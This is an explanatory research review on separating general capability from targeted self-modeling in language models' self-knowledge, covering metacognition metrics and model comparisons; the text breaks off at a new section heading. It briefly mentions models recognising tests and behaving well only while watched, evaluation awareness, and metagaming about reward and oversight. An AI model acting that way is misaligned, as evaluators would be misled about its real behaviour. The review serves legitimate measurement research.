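# Separating general capability gains from targeted self-modeling in trained models

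## What are the rival explanations for better self-knowledge?

In research on large language models, self-knowledge means accurate information that a model can use or report about itself, including its abilities, errors, identity, internal states or circumstances. Models that have gone through reasoning training, which teaches a model to work at length before it answers, often score higher on tests of self-knowledge. They also score higher in mathematics, science and programming, so it is unclear why self-knowledge improves. It may be a by-product of general capability, meaning whatever raises a model's scores across many unrelated tasks. Or it may come from training that specifically rewards or teaches self-modeling, which is how a model internally represents and predicts itself. The answer matters for safety testing because a model that recognises a test can behave well for as long as the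 test lasts. Developers can remove or add more of a single training ingredient, but if self-knowledge comes from general capability, they get it with every stronger model whether they want it or not.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem on a small scale by comparing three 14-billion-parameter models with the same underlying architecture. Qwen2.5-14B is an ordinary chat model. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was trained on long worked solutions written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. DeepCoder-14B is R1-Distill-Qwen-14B after further reinforcement learning on programming problems. Each model answered the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, five times over and stated its confidence in each answer. Accuracy was 11.3% for the chat model, 46.7% for R1-Distill and 57.7% for DeepCoder. The AUROC, which is the chance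 that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one (0.5 is chance level), rose in the same order, from 0.670 to 0.847 to 0.873.

The models got better at mathematics and at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. Neither ability improved on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where accuracy stayed between 5% and 6% and AUROC stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. Reasoning training even seems to have done some harm there. Across SimpleQA and a similar benchmark, FreshQA, the chat model declined to answer 1,136 times, while R1-Distill declined 102 times and DeepCoder 103 times, with no gain in accuracy.

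### How developers train a model

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage of its training in *Olmo 3* and released the checkpoints, the copies of the model saved along the way. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (word fragment) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, and then in another 100 billion chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge. This produces a base model, which continues text and has no settled character as an assistant. The developers deliberately put instructions and thinking traces into the last part of the pre-training data, so even the base model is not a clean baseline for the present question.

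Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective on different text. The model learns to reproduce good answers to users' requests and, in the reasoning version of Olmo 3, long chains of thought.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the better answer (y₊) relative to the worse one (y₋). It minimises −log σ(β[r(y₊) − r(y₋)]), where σ is the logistic function and r(y) is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to answer y divided by the probability a frozen reference copy gives to it. β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version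 of Olmo 3 was trained on about 200,000 such pairs.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training scores them with a reward. Reasoning training mostly uses verifiable rewards, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines by tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as mathematics problems. In a common method, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the best-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model and rewarded only correct answers and correct format, neither of which concerns the model itself. The model began to verify its work and reconsider its steps without any instruction to do so.

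### What researchers measure

*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), covers about a dozen abilities as forms of monitoring one's own cognition. Most work on reasoning models concerns confidence in answers, as in the AIME case. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its most common measure is AUROC, which is imperfect because it also changes with accuracy. *AwarenessBench* (2026) uses a simpler variant, in which the model answers a question and then, in a separate turn, answers yes or no when asked whether it was able to answer correctly.

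In other tests, researchers ask a model to predict its own behaviour, then run it to check the prediction. They also test whether models can identify themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models correctly named their own model family in 314 trials and failed or refused in six, while the non-reasoning models seemed to have no clear idea which model they were.

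Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can appear in the model's writing, as it increasingly did during the training of OpenAI's o3, or in its internal activations, where researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. One test is whether a model can detect changes to its internal states. Researchers compute an activation pattern that represents a concept such as "bread", add it to the model's activations while it runs, and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought.

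A gain on one of these tests need not mean a gain on another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the evidence on situational awareness and argues that the studies do not distinguish between calibration, memorisation, consistent behaviour and true self-modeling. It also notes that scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad academic exam.

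### Four explanations

**General capability.** The simplest explanation is that self-knowledge improves with general competence. A model that can solve a competition problem can also check proposed solutions, including its own. This requires mathematical ability but no representation of itself. The SimpleQA result fits this explanation, since accuracy and AUROC both stayed flat. So does the association between model size and metacognitive ability that Liu and colleagues find across studies, although they warn that it rests on few data points, mostly from models below 9 billion parameters or proprietary models of undisclosed size.

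But more reasoning does not always help. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that longer reasoning made models more confident in their answers to questions they got wrong at every depth of reasoning. Calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose by 7 percentage points in OpenAI's o3-mini between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, and by 2 points in a Claude model.

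**Targeted pressure.** Here the training signal depends on facts about the model itself. What 17 times 24 makes is the same for every model. Whether this particular model will get the product right differs from model to model, and a reward for answering that question correctly is targeted in the sense meant here. *KnowRL* (2025) describes a plain case: RL that rewards a model for consistent judgements about which tasks it can and cannot do, with reported gains in self-knowledge for an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. (Consistency is not accuracy, and in principle a model that steadily overrates itself could collect this reward too.)

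*Metacognition as Reward* (2026) is a mixed case. Its reward sums separate scores for identifying the knowledge a task needs, following the model's own stated plan, and answering correctly. Only the plan score depends on the model's own conduct.

Ordinary RL might create pressure toward self-modeling without anyone designing it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a model will earn more reward on many tasks if it uses information about its own abilities and its supervisors' wishes. One sign of this pressure may be metagaming, which is reasoning about grading, reward or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that metagaming rose across checkpoints in one line of RL training. Targeted pressure is a weaker explanation for the detection of injected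 thoughts because, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, models never encounter such injections in training, so whatever detects them must have developed for some other purpose.

**Elicitation.** Training may change how readily a model shows what it already knew. Researchers debate the same question about reasoning in general. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that all the reasoning paths of an RL-trained model already exist in its base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this with 29 school-level mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right after it. The pre-RL model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. However, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a family of puzzles that a model never fully solved in 128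 attempts each, but on which it reached 100% after staged RL. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described the question as debated.

The most striking evidence that elicitation can improve self-knowledge comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which tested whether training a chat model to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts. Removing the refusal direction from the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B, without further training, raised the share of injected concepts that the model noticed from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The base model lacked this ability, since it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. Elicitation can therefore explain the increase but not the origin of the ability.

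*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a milder example. Reasoning models had better calibrated confidence than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons, and non-reasoning models also improved when examples in the prompt led them to try alternatives and backtrack. However, in the paper's tables, the rows for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical in every column. One of them is probably a copying error, which would put six of the 36 comparisons in doubt.

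**Exposure to text about AI systems.** A model can learn about itself by reading about similar systems. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, without examples of the behaviour described. One description said that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German. The models could then answer as Pangolin in German, although the prompt never mentioned German. This worked only when the training set contained many paraphrases of each description.

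Exposure can also teach a model the wrong identity. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) collects cases of models that identified themselves as another company's product, and one developer, iFlytek, blamed datasets that many companies share. The best controlled evidence is about alignment rather than self-knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. The standard model chose the misaligned action in 45% of test scenarios, compared with 31% when most AI-related text was filtered out and 9% when about 1% of text about well-behaved AI systems was added. The differences shrank after SFT and DPO but did not disappear.

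All four explanations may apply to the AIME case. R1-Distill became more capable by imitating another model's written doubts and corrections. This imitation is a kind of exposure, and it may also have changed how the model reports confidence.

### The quantity to isolate

Reasoning training makes a model more capable, and more capable models judge themselves better. Training may also improve self-knowledge directly, and researchers want to measure this direct effect. Let C be general capability, S self-knowledge, and T equal 0 before training and 1 after. If the relations are linear, training raises C by a, and S equals bC + dT plus a constant. The total gain in S is then ab + d, where ab is the gain through capability and d is the direct effect.

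AUROC rose by 0.20 from Qwen2.5-14B to DeepCoder-14B. Suppose training added 10 points of capability, each worth 0.015 of AUROC (both numbers are invented). Then 0.15 of the gain came through capability (C), and the remaining 0.05 came through the direct arrow.

Even a perfect estimate of d would not prove targeted pressure, since elicitation and exposure can also raise S without raising C. An estimate of d could also be too low. Checking one's own work helps in solving problems, so S probably affects C as well as being affected by it; Liu and colleagues cite a study in which better self-verification led to better reasoning. Holding capability fixed then removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. Researchers also can't observe C directly and have to use benchmark scores in its place.

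Another pair of models in Zeng and colleagues shows that accuracy on one benchmark can be a misleading stand-in for general capability. Skywork-32B is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B after RL on mathematics. Its AIME accuracy was lower (51.3% against 65.7%), but its AUROC was higher (0.928 against 0.813). These results alone would suggest a pure direct effect, but its general capability may well have improved, since its accuracy on LiveBench's reasoning questions was higher (84.7% against 73.3%).

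### What each explanation predicts

Researchers have five main ways to distinguish the explanations. They can compare models with equal capability scores. They can test whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model given the same information does. They can regress self-knowledge on general benchmark scores and examine the residual, the part the benchmarks don't explain. They can follow one model through its training stages, or they can change one part of training and hold the rest fixed.

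| Test | General capability | Targeted pressure | Elicitation | Exposure to text about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | No gap at equal capability | Gap in favour of the model whose reward depended on itself | Gap that narrows with a better prompt | Gap in favour of the model with more or newer text about AI |
| Self-versus-other prediction | A stronger outside model predicts as well or better | Self-prediction wins, by more after training | Self-prediction wins before training too, if the prompt is right | No advantage over an outsider that read the same text |
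| Regression on general benchmarks | Residual near zero | Positive residual for models with such rewards | Residual that shifts with prompt and answer format | Residual that follows the date and content of the training data |
| Stage comparison | S rises wherever C rises | S jumps at the stage whose signal depends on the model | Reports jump at one stage, but probes find the information earlier | S is present after pre-training, or arrives with new text in SFT |
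| Changed ingredient | Any training that raises C equally raises S equally | Taking out the self-dependent reward removes the gain | Prompting or removing refusal reproduces the gain without training | Filtering out text about AI lowers S |

Some of these predictions separate the explanations better than others. A gap between matched models is evidence against general capability but does little to distinguish the other explanations. Targeted pressure remains possible even if self-prediction has no advantage, because a reward can teach a model facts about itself that an outsider could also learn from its transcripts. Comparisons between training stages are hard to interpret because several things change together. In Olmo 3, for example, SFT brings new text, a new style of answer and higher benchmark scores. Changing one ingredient comes closest to isolating a single cause, but it can take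 a lot of compute. Each pre-training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors.

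## How much of a self-knowledge score is general ability?

Many of the usual scores for comparing self-knowledge across models or training stages improve when a model simply gets more answers right. Suppose one model answers 60% of its questions correctly and always gives 60% as its confidence, while another answers 90% correctly and always gives 90%. Neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, because it never changes.

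The two models still have very different Brier scores. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The 60% model, which always states 0.6 confidence, gets 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The 90% model, which always states 0.9, gets 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If training turned the 60% model into the 90% model, the lower Brier score would look like a large gain in self-knowledge, but it would come entirely from better answers.

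The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared gap between each confidence level and the accuracy at that level. Resolution is the squared gap between accuracy at each level and overall accuracy. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is overall accuracy. Reliability and resolution are both zero for the two constant models, so their Brier scores equal p(1 − p).

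Another model could also be right 60% of the time but have confidence that varies with its accuracy. On half the questions it gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and on the other half it gives 30% and is right 30% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.15, which is better than 0.24 but still worse than the 0.09 of the model that gives 90% on every question and is right 90% of the time.

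To compute calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, then average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. All three models score a perfect zero. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives an example of the opposite failure, in which a model is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence on every right answer and 60% on every wrong one. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16.

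Accuracy can also change calibration error directly. A model that always reports 95% confidence has an error of 0.35 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.05 when it is right 90% of the time. Many models are overconfident, so better answers alone will often make them look better calibrated.

Yes-or-no questions about the model's own answers have the same weakness. *AwarenessBench* asks such questions, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model with 80% accuracy that always answers "yes, I was right" will appear 80% accurate about itself. That paper instead compares how often the model answers yes after right and wrong answers. The measure, d′type2, is z(yes rate when right) − z(yes rate when wrong), where z converts a proportion to standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. A model that answers yes equally often in both cases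 scores zero.

### Why better answers also raise AUROC

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for both constant models and 0.81 for the model that gives confidences of 90% and 30%, so it doesn't mislead here as the Brier score does. But AUROC still depends on how well the model does the task.

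Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, provides a measure of task performance called d′ (d-prime). Suppose a model has to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory treats the model's evidence as a single number x, drawn from one normal curve for positive sentences and another for negative ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves, which researchers calculate as z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). If the model calls 84% of positive sentences positive and 16% of negative sentences positive, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

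An ideal observer in this theory answers according to the side of a cut-off on which x falls, and takes its confidence from the distance between x and the cut-off. Nobody could make better use of the same evidence. Its AUROC follows from a short argument. Give the observer one positive and one negative sentence and ask which is the more positive. It is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If its separate judgements of the two sentences are both right, the comparison is right too, and if both are wrong, so is the comparison. If one is right and one is wrong, the comparison is right exactly when the right judgement has the higher confidence, and the chance of that is the AUROC. With an unbiased cut-off, the observer judges a single sentence correctly with probability p = Φ(d′/2), so

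Φ(d′/√2) = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC.

Solving for AUROC gives these values:

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

The observer judges itself perfectly in every row, yet its AUROC rises by 0.24. The gain on the AIME problems between Qwen2.5-14B and DeepCoder-14B was 0.20. The formula doesn't apply to AIME, where answers are whole numbers rather than a choice between two options, but it shows that a gain of that size is possible without using the available evidence any better.

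To allow for this, psychologists calculate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. They estimate it by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed counts of each rating, taken separately for right and wrong answers, most probable. Because meta-d′ and d′ have the same units, they can divide one by the other to get M-ratio = meta-d′/d′. This is the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency, meaning sensitivity relative to the model's task performance. A value of 1 means that confidence uses all the information behind the answers.

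Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied both AUROC and M-ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model did 20,000 trials of the sentiment task and 10,000 of each of the others. Five of the nine results show the problem:

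| Model and task | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sentiment | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek, sentiment | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

GPT-5's M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, while its AUROC varied with d′. Across all the results, the rank correlation between AUROC and d′ was 0.9. DeepSeek on sentiment had a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing but a lower M-ratio.

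Task performance doesn't explain all of the variation in AUROC, however. GPT-5's meta-d′ on speech or writing was 2.0, which would give an ideal observer with finely graded confidence an AUROC of 0.80, but the observed value was 0.73. This is probably because the models used only part of the five-point scale on this task, and ties pull AUROC towards 0.5. In principle, AUROC does not depend on whether someone is generally confident or cautious, as *The future of metacognition research* states, but a coarse scale can still lower it.

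### The dispute over M-ratio

M-ratio became popular because researchers believed it was independent of task performance, and some still use it that way. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025), for example, describes it as reflecting metacognitive performance regardless of sensitivity in the task.

The largest test of that belief covers 17 measures and uses human data. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared easy and hard versions of the same perceptual tasks in three datasets with 970 participants in total. A measure that captures only metacognition should not change when the stimulus becomes easier to see. The change from hard to easy, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), was 2.29 for AUROC and 2.47 for meta-d′, which are very large effects. M-ratio, which divides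 meta-d′ by d′, fell slightly (−0.18). Subtracting d′ instead did worse (−0.58), and Rahnev advises against using differences to correct for performance.

Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, had already found in simulations and human data that M-ratio depends on task performance, but much less than the difference does. Rausch, Hellmann and Zehetleitner (2023), in *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion by simulating data from several models of how confidence arises, using parameters fitted to real experiments. The correlation between M-ratio and task performance ranged from negligible to very large, depending on the model and the parameters. A difference in M-ratio between two conditions might therefore reflect only a difference in performance.

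Researchers disagree about whether to keep using M-ratio. Rahnev still recommends it as the default, because none of the other 16 measures is clearly better. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge the challenge and also recommend M-ratio wherever it applies. Others are looking for a replacement. *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice* (2026) proposes a ratio derived from a model of how people learn the value of options. It reports no significant difference in this ratio between two levels of difficulty, but one non-significant result is weak evidence that the ratio is independent of difficulty. Knecht, Franz and Meyen, in *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, compare M-ratio with measures from information theory, which, unlike M-ratio, do not assume normally distributed noise.

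If M-ratio tends to fall slightly as performance improves, then a model whose M-ratio rises after training has probably improved in more than accuracy. A flat M-ratio is harder to interpret. Rahnev's result may not carry over to training, because he changed the difficulty of the stimulus for the same people, while training changes the observer. Simulations by Rausch and colleagues also suggest that M-ratio's error could be quite different in size for a language model, whose confidence may arise in a way that none of the psychological models describes.

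A reliable M-ratio estimate also requires a lot of data and a task that is not too hard. Dividing by a d′ close to zero produces unstable values, so Rahnev recommends a d′ above 1, or about 69% accuracy in a two-choice task. Even with 10,000 trials and a d′ of 1.24, the 95% interval for Mistral's M-ratio on the missing-"the" task ran from 0.58 to 0.81.

### Cacioli's study of open-ended questions

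Most questions people ask a language model do not have just two possible answers. Cacioli tried to measure metacognitive efficiency on such questions, and his paper has had two substantial corrections.

Cacioli tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B in its base and instruct versions, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures (settings for how randomly a model chooses words), for a total of 224,000 trials. He measured confidence by the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, not by a rating the model stated. He concedes that this measures fluency as well as self-assessment, but it avoids the clustering of stated ratings. A study he cites found that more than 78% of stated ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fall on three round numbers.

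The first version of the paper reported M-ratios, which divide meta-d′ by d′. Normally d′ measures how well a model tells two kinds of stimulus apart, and meta-d′ measures how well its confidence tells its right answers from its wrong ones. The task didn't have two kinds of stimulus, so Cacioli used right and wrong answers instead and treated the level of confidence as the response. With this substitution, d′ also measures how well confidence tells right from wrong, and it comes from the same table of counts as meta-d′. The M-ratio is then close to 1 for any model.

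The theory assumes that confidence is equally spread out for right and wrong answers, and the ratio differed from 1 mostly because this assumption failed. Cacioli measures the difference in spread with the z-ROC slope, which is the standard deviation of the evidence for wrong answers divided by that for right answers. The slope's rank correlation with the M-ratio was 0.95. Slopes ranged from 0.78 to 1.18 in the latest version of the paper. When the slope s differs from 1, he replaces d′ with dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × the intercept of the z-ROC line.

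Noise can also change the M-ratio. In a follow-up to the first version, *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 questions with its weights stored in 16 bits and compressed to roughly 5. Of four subjects, arts and literature had the worst M-ratio in the compressed format (0.61) and the best in the 16-bit format (1.54). The ranking of subjects by AUROC was the same in both. All the d′ values were below 0.9, so the M-ratios were unstable as well as conceptually doubtful.

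The second version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, dated 15 July 2026, replaced M-ratio with a measure from information theory:

meta-I2r = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H(correct) is the entropy of correctness, which measures how uncertain you are about whether an answer is right if you know only the model's overall accuracy p. In bits, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0.97 at 60% accuracy and 0.47 at 90%. I(correct; confidence) is the mutual information, which measures how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Meta-I2r is the mutual information divided by the entropy. It is 0 if confidence gives no information about correctness and 1 if it fully determines correctness. Both constant models get 0. The model that gives 90% and 30% reduces the uncertainty from 0.97 to 0.68 bits on average, so its meta-I2r is 0.30.

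Finite samples inflate estimates of mutual information, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracted the amount that remained by chance. The measure doesn't require normal distributions and works for any kind of question.

Version 3, later in July, withdrew version 2's finding that ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. The reversal had appeared on both sets of questions, and it seemed important because it suggested that better models' confidence is a poorer guide to their errors.

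The error was in the grading program, which counted an answer as right only if it matched an accepted answer exactly or very closely, so a long answer that contained the right name could be marked wrong. It marked too many of the answers from Mistral, the most verbose of the four models, as wrong. This lowered Mistral's accuracy and raised its meta-I2r, probably because the marks then depended partly on the length and wording of the answer, as the average log-probability does. The corrected program accepts answers that contain the right one.

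| Model | Accuracy, version 2 | meta-I2r, version 2 | Average over four subjects, version 2 | Average over four subjects, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 0.328 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 42.8% | 0.292 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 0.276 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 0.143 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The last two columns are simple averages of meta-I2r over history, arts, geography and science, the four subjects that both versions report. Mistral's value fell by about 40%, while the other three barely changed. The rank correlation between accuracy and meta-I2r became −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. With four models, even −0.80 is weak evidence of an inverse relationship, since four of the 24 possible orderings give a correlation that low or lower.

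In the corrected figures, the base Llama-3 model answered 47.8% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and the instruct model 58.4%. When Cacioli kept only the half of the answers with the highest confidence, accuracy rose to 74.0% for the base model and 82.8% for the instruct model. The base model gained more (26.3 points against 24.4), and ranking the four models by meta-I2r gives the same order as ranking them by this gain. So instruction training made Llama-3 more accurate without making its confidence more informative overall. The difference in meta-I2r was largest in science, where it was 0.256 for the base model and 0.140 for the instruct model, but the instruct model scored higher in sports and popular culture. This result covers one pair of models and only confidence measured from token probabilities, so the instruct model might still do better at stating its confidence in words.

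Changing the temperature separates accuracy from self-knowledge within one model. As temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, accuracy fell, but meta-I2r varied by less than 0.03 in three of the four models and by 0.10 in the fourth, the Llama-3 base model.

Cacioli calls meta-I2r a measure of metacognitive efficiency, but it does not correct for ability the way M-ratio does in a two-choice task. Dividing by H(correct) adjusts for how often the model is right, not for how hard its errors are to spot. A weak model makes many obvious mistakes with low confidence, while a strong model's remaining mistakes may be near misses that look like right answers. Version 2 used this argument to explain the inverse link, which has since disappeared, but the measure still has this limitation. In Cacioli's data, meta-I2r ranks the four models in the same order as AUROC on both sets of questions, so it is better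 read as another measure of sensitivity. On open-ended questions, accuracy could therefore raise or lower a sensitivity score, and there is no standard way to remove the effect.

### What a good score should report

| Measure | Does it change with task accuracy? |
|---|---|
| Brier score | Yes, even with no self-knowledge at all |
| Calibration error | Often, because better answers shrink overconfidence |
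| Share of correct yes-or-no judgements about one's own answers | Yes, even with no self-knowledge at all |
| AUROC, d′type2 and meta-d′ | Chance level or zero without self-knowledge, but the best possible value rises with d′ |
| M-ratio | Slightly in human data, perhaps more elsewhere; needs a two-choice task |
| meta-I2r | Adjusts for the share of right answers, but not for how subtle the errors are |

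Any claim about the effect of training needs at least accuracy, a measure of calibration and a measure of sensitivity, all on the same questions. Readers of a Brier score also need the baseline p(1 − p), which is the score a model with accuracy p would get by giving every answer a confidence of p. If a model's Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.09 and the baseline improves by the same amount, higher accuracy can explain the whole gain, and the score is no evidence of better self-knowledge.

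Where the task allows, researchers should use two-choice questions and report d′, meta-d′ and M-ratio. Rahnev adds that they should use a single difficulty level, because mixing levels inflates the scores, and should check M-ratio against measures biased in the opposite direction. One such measure, meta-uncertainty, rose very slightly as the task got easier (d = 0.06), but it is much noisier than the others. For open-ended questions, the best available measures are AUROC and meta-I2r with a shuffled baseline, reported separately for each subject.

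Researchers should also report how they measured each model's confidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that token probabilities usually separate right from wrong answers better than the confidence a model puts into words. Comparing one model's probabilities with another's stated confidence therefore also measures the difference between the two methods. Because training changes how models write, researchers also need to check the grading by hand for each model. Cacioli's corrected grading program still rejects some right answers. People who checked 630 more responses, without knowing which model had written them, found that 18.4% of the rejected ones were correct, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

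The most useful thing to publish is the raw record of each trial, with the question, answer, mark and confidence. *metasignal* (2026), a Python package, uses such records from two-choice tasks to compute all 17 of Rahnev's measures and, with an optional extension, measures from information theory. Because Cacioli had kept his records, he could re-mark the same answers, and he found that his main result came from how they had been marked.

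## What do comparisons between models of similar ability show?

No standard score fully removes the effect of ability, so researchers also try to compare models that are equally capable. If one of two such models has more self-knowledge, general capability cannot explain the difference. The hard part of these capability-matched comparisons is making sure that the models really are equally capable.

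### How researchers match models

One option is to compare a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model built from the same pre-trained network. The two share an architecture, a size and nearly all their pre-training text. Their general capability differs because reasoning training is meant to raise it, so the researcher also needs a task on which both do equally well. The models will still differ in how long they think, how they write and what text they saw after pre-training.

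Another option is to compare models from different developers that have the same capability score. This works for models that have no non-reasoning relative, but it controls only for the score. The models may still differ in size, age, pre-training text and what their developers rewarded.

Researchers can also compare variants of one model that differ only in late training, such as versions with and without training to refuse harmful requests. The variants share the same pre-training and probably have similar capability. However, late training can change both what a model knows and what it will report, and few people outside the developers have access to such variants.

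### Reasoning models and their relatives

Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with their non-reasoning relatives. To keep accuracy similar, they included two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, on which long reasoning helps little. Each model worked out an answer, reasoned about how confident it was, and then chose one of ten confidence bands. Three of the reasoning models rarely reasoned about their confidence on their own, so the researchers inserted a sentence that made them do so. The results held when the non-reasoning models were given a two-step prompt.

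The table gives the non-reasoning model's result first and the reasoning model's second, for 1,000 questions from each set.

| Pair | Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 71.8%, 72.7% | 0.129, 0.042 | 0.769, 0.782 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81.4%, 82.4% | 0.084, 0.029 | 0.675, 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | TriviaQA | 71.5%, 68.7% | 0.130, 0.104 | 0.749, 0.763 |
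| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 64.0%, 57.0% | 0.246, 0.209 | 0.643, 0.721 |

On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 got fewer questions right than GLM-4 but was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so higher accuracy cannot explain this gain.

Most of the improvement is in calibration. Qwen2.5-Instruct gave 85% or 95% confidence to more than four fifths of its TriviaQA answers, while R1-Distill spread its confidence more widely. R1-Distill's AUROC was only 0.013 higher, which is less than the standard error of about 0.015 for an AUROC from 1,000 such questions. GLM's gain of 0.10 is far too large to be noise. Excluding QwQ and Qwen3, whose identical figures probably include a copying error, all four remaining reasoning models had a higher AUROC than their related models on both sets of questions. The finding that reasoning models have a higher AUROC is therefore fairly reliable, though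 most of the gains are small.

The three exceptions among the 36 comparisons came from multiple-choice tests, where some non-reasoning models had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues found that these models reported 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it was not, they picked the closest option and reported 85%. This difference in confidence helps predict whether the answer is right, but it comes from the options and not from any knowledge the model has of itself.

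Models with equal accuracy on trivia can also differ in general capability. GLM-Z1 and R1-Distill reason better overall than their relatives, and a better reasoner may be better at weighing the evidence for any answer, including its own. These pairs show that self-knowledge can improve without the model answering more questions correctly, but not that the improvement is independent of general capability.

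### Equal performance across developers

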